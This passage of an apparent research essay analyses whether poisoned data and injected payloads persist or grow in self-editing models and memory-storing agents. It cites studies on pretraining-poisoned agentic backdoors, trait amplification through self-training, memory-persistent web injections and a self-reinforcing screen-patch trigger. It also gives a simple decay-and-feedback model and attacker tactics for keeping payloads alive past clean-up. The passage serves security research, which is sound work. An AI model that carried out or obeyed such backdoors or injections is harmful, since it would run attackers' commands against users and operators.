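These figures also give a very rough rate of decay. If the ordinary backdoors had faded steadily over the 3,000 steps, the fifty weight changes from the ferry self-edit would have left 96% or 97% of the effect. But the actual decline was uneven, the size of a step differs between the two systems, and the backdoor started out very strong, after training on more than 2,300 pairs of examples.

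How the training text expresses a payload can matter more than how long the clean training lasts. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put poisoned documents into the initial training data of small models, then trained the models as agents on clean data only. Some documents were sample conversations in which a trigger led to a harmful command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine repair. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on the prose still issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts after all the clean training. The conversations mostly left a much weaker backdoor.

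This is worrying for SEAL, because a list of implications is more like the prose than the conversations. But the poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or roughly 100 million tokens, while a self-edit may have a hundred. The backdoor also rarely fired before the clean fine-tuning, because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format. So benign training can bring out a planted behaviour as well as wear it down, and an operator who tests a base model early may see nothing wrong.

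Whether a planted behaviour lasts also depends on the subject of the later training. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), which plants triggers for useful purposes, reports that these behaviours often survived further training on similar instructions but could weaken after training on code. Data that directly opposes a behaviour may be better at removing it. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code realigned a model that had become broadly misaligned after learning from insecure code. Self-edits about tax law or bird migration don't oppose a fondness for a ferry company, so they would remove it only as a side effect.

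### A simple model of feedback

Suppose that a share r of the payload's effect survives each update, and that the later self-edits add back a share g by repeating the payload. After n updates, an effect that started at e₀ becomes

eₙ = (r + g)ⁿ e₀

The effect fades if r + g is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The values below are illustrative, and nobody has measured r or g in SEAL.

| Survives each update, r | Added back, g | Effect after ten updates, as a share of the original |
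| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 259% |
| 0.97 | 0 | 74% |
| 0.97 | 0.05 | 122% |

In the growing cases, the effect can't grow indefinitely, because a model can show a behaviour in at most 100% of its answers. The last two rows use the rough decay rate from the coding models. When an effect fades that slowly, a small amount of feedback is enough to reverse the decline.

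For a narrow payload such as a false date, g is probably close to zero. It might be a little higher for pages on related subjects, such as the town's history, since the beliefs Slocum and colleagues implanted also affected answers on related subjects. It could be much higher for a habit of recommending a product or flattering people. Such a habit fits into almost any self-edit, and it might also pass through text that doesn't show it, as in subliminal learning between copies of one model.

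There is a limit on how far this feedback can go. If a model trains on a large, unselected sample of its own text, under the same prompt that produced it, the average gradient is zero:

E[∇ log p_θ(x)] = 0, for x sampled from p_θ

Training on its own writing can maintain a model's slant but doesn't consistently increase it. In the simple model, g can therefore at most replace what an update would otherwise erase, so with r at 0.8, g would be at most about 0.2. The effect can grow only if something makes the self-edits more slanted than the model that writes them. Selection could do this if slanted self-edits happened to earn higher rewards, and so could additional slanted documents. SEAL also departs from the formula's assumptions by writing self-edits with a document in the prompt, training without it, and using only a few samples. These differences could strengthen or weaken the effect.

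### Models that train on their own output

Experimental results are mostly consistent with that limit. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. Each model then wrote training data for the next. Another model scored the trait's strength out of 100, and the team counted a rise of at least 15 points at the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

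In most of the tests, each cycle started again from the original weights, so a trait could pass to the next cycle only through the text. With enough examples per cycle, one trait held roughly steady for 20 cycles. When the models wrote free-form documents, the format closest to a self-edit, a trait grew in 12 of 270 runs. The team also reran cases of growth from the chat-style tests with new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts that reused the first model in the chain, but in only 1 of 170 that retrained that model as well. Where a trait did grow, the writing usually became incoherent, and one model with the optimistic trait eventually produced little except emojis.

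In a further test, Roe and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on its own documents without resetting it, which more closely resembles a self-editing system that keeps its weights. They again found no significant amplification, though they tried this on only one small model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, did produce reliable growth. The favoured answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, so every cycle pushed the model further from its starting point. Resetting the weights before each cycle mostly stopped the growth. SEAL's outer loop also selects self-edits, but it trains the model to imitate the selected ones without training it to avoid the rest. An operator who kept updating a model on users' preferences would come closer to the conditions for growth, especially if users liked the trait.

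These results probably overstate how easily a trait would persist in SEAL. The models answered open-ended requests for advice or continued a neutral opening line, and both tasks leave more room for a mystical or gloomy tone than the lists of implications that SEAL generates.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) is evidence that the effect can grow. It measured a gender gap in how well models identified people's professions from their biographies. The gap stayed between about 11 and 13 over repeated training on human-written text but reached between 14 and 20 on synthetic text, and it generally grew before the models' broader knowledge declined significantly. However, no attacker had planted this bias, and the models had probably learned it from their original training data. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that repeated self-training amplifies a model's prior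 biases, provided that the way models learn from their prompts approximates Bayesian inference. If so, a payload that agrees with what a model already tends to do, such as flattery, is more likely to grow than one that goes against it.

### Agents that store text

The most dramatic reports of lasting attacks come from agents whose weights never change after deployment. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, February 2026) describes an attack on agents that save notes from one session and read them in the next. The attacker could only publish web pages. The agents, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, first did tasks that led them to a hostile page, then did 20 or more rounds of unrelated tasks.

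One type of agent kept only its most recent text, so an ordinary injection disappeared once newer text replaced it. The team's payload stayed in memory in every round because it made the agent return to the hostile page before acting, which added a new copy each time. The other type of agent searched a database of notes. The team surrounded the payload with sentences on many subjects so that it would match unrelated searches, and the database ended up with about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections.

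The renewal in the first type comes from rereading the source. If each rereading adds a fixed amount h to the effect, the simple model becomes

eₙ₊₁ = (r + g) eₙ + h

When r + g is below 1, the effect settles at h / (1 − r − g). With invented values of r = 0.8, g = 0.1 and h = 2 percentage points, it levels off at 20 points instead of dying out. An attacker could get the same result against a self-editing model by publishing new pages regularly, without any feedback from the model's own writing.

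Rewriting weakened the attack. It succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its history word for word, about 12% when the agent wrote reflections on it, and between 3% and 15% when the agent distilled it into lessons. Yang and colleagues say rewriting is not a valid defence, and a 15% chance of an agent running an attacker's command is too high. But for self-editing, the drop is more informative than the perfect retention, because a self-edit is also a rewrite.

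*EVOLVATTACK* (Zou, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) reports an effect that grows. The agents operate phones and computers by looking at screenshots. The attacker poisons part of the model's fine-tuning data before release, so that a small coloured patch on the screen triggers an unwanted action, but only if the agent's memory already contains examples of that action. At first the attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. Once the agent performs the action by chance, it saves a record, which makes the next success more likely. Within 100 interactions the success rate passes 95%.

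That growth depended on favourable conditions. The attacker had trained the feedback into the weights, including the occasional early success that starts it, and someone who only writes documents can't do that. The success rate rose fastest in runs where every screenshot carried the patch, and more gradually when the team raised the share of patched screenshots in stages. The agents also worked through recorded screenshots, not live software. The failure of a clean-up does carry over. Zou and colleagues deleted every stored payload from one agent at round 13, and the attack still returned to 100% because the tendency to produce payloads was in the weights. The malicious skills in EVOMAL also sometimes outlasted a clean-up.

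Results from agents that store text are an imperfect guide to what happens in weights. A saved instruction doesn't change, so it can work as well on the hundredth reading as on the first, whereas each weight update can blur what earlier updates taught. The agent results therefore overstate how long an effect would last in weights. They also understate how hard it would be to remove, because an operator can read and delete a suspicious note but can't search a weight matrix for the claim that 1931 was the ferry's first year.

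A separate adapter for each document falls between the two, because an operator can delete it but not read it. Later updates don't change the adapter, so the payload doesn't fade and has its full effect whenever the system loads the adapter.
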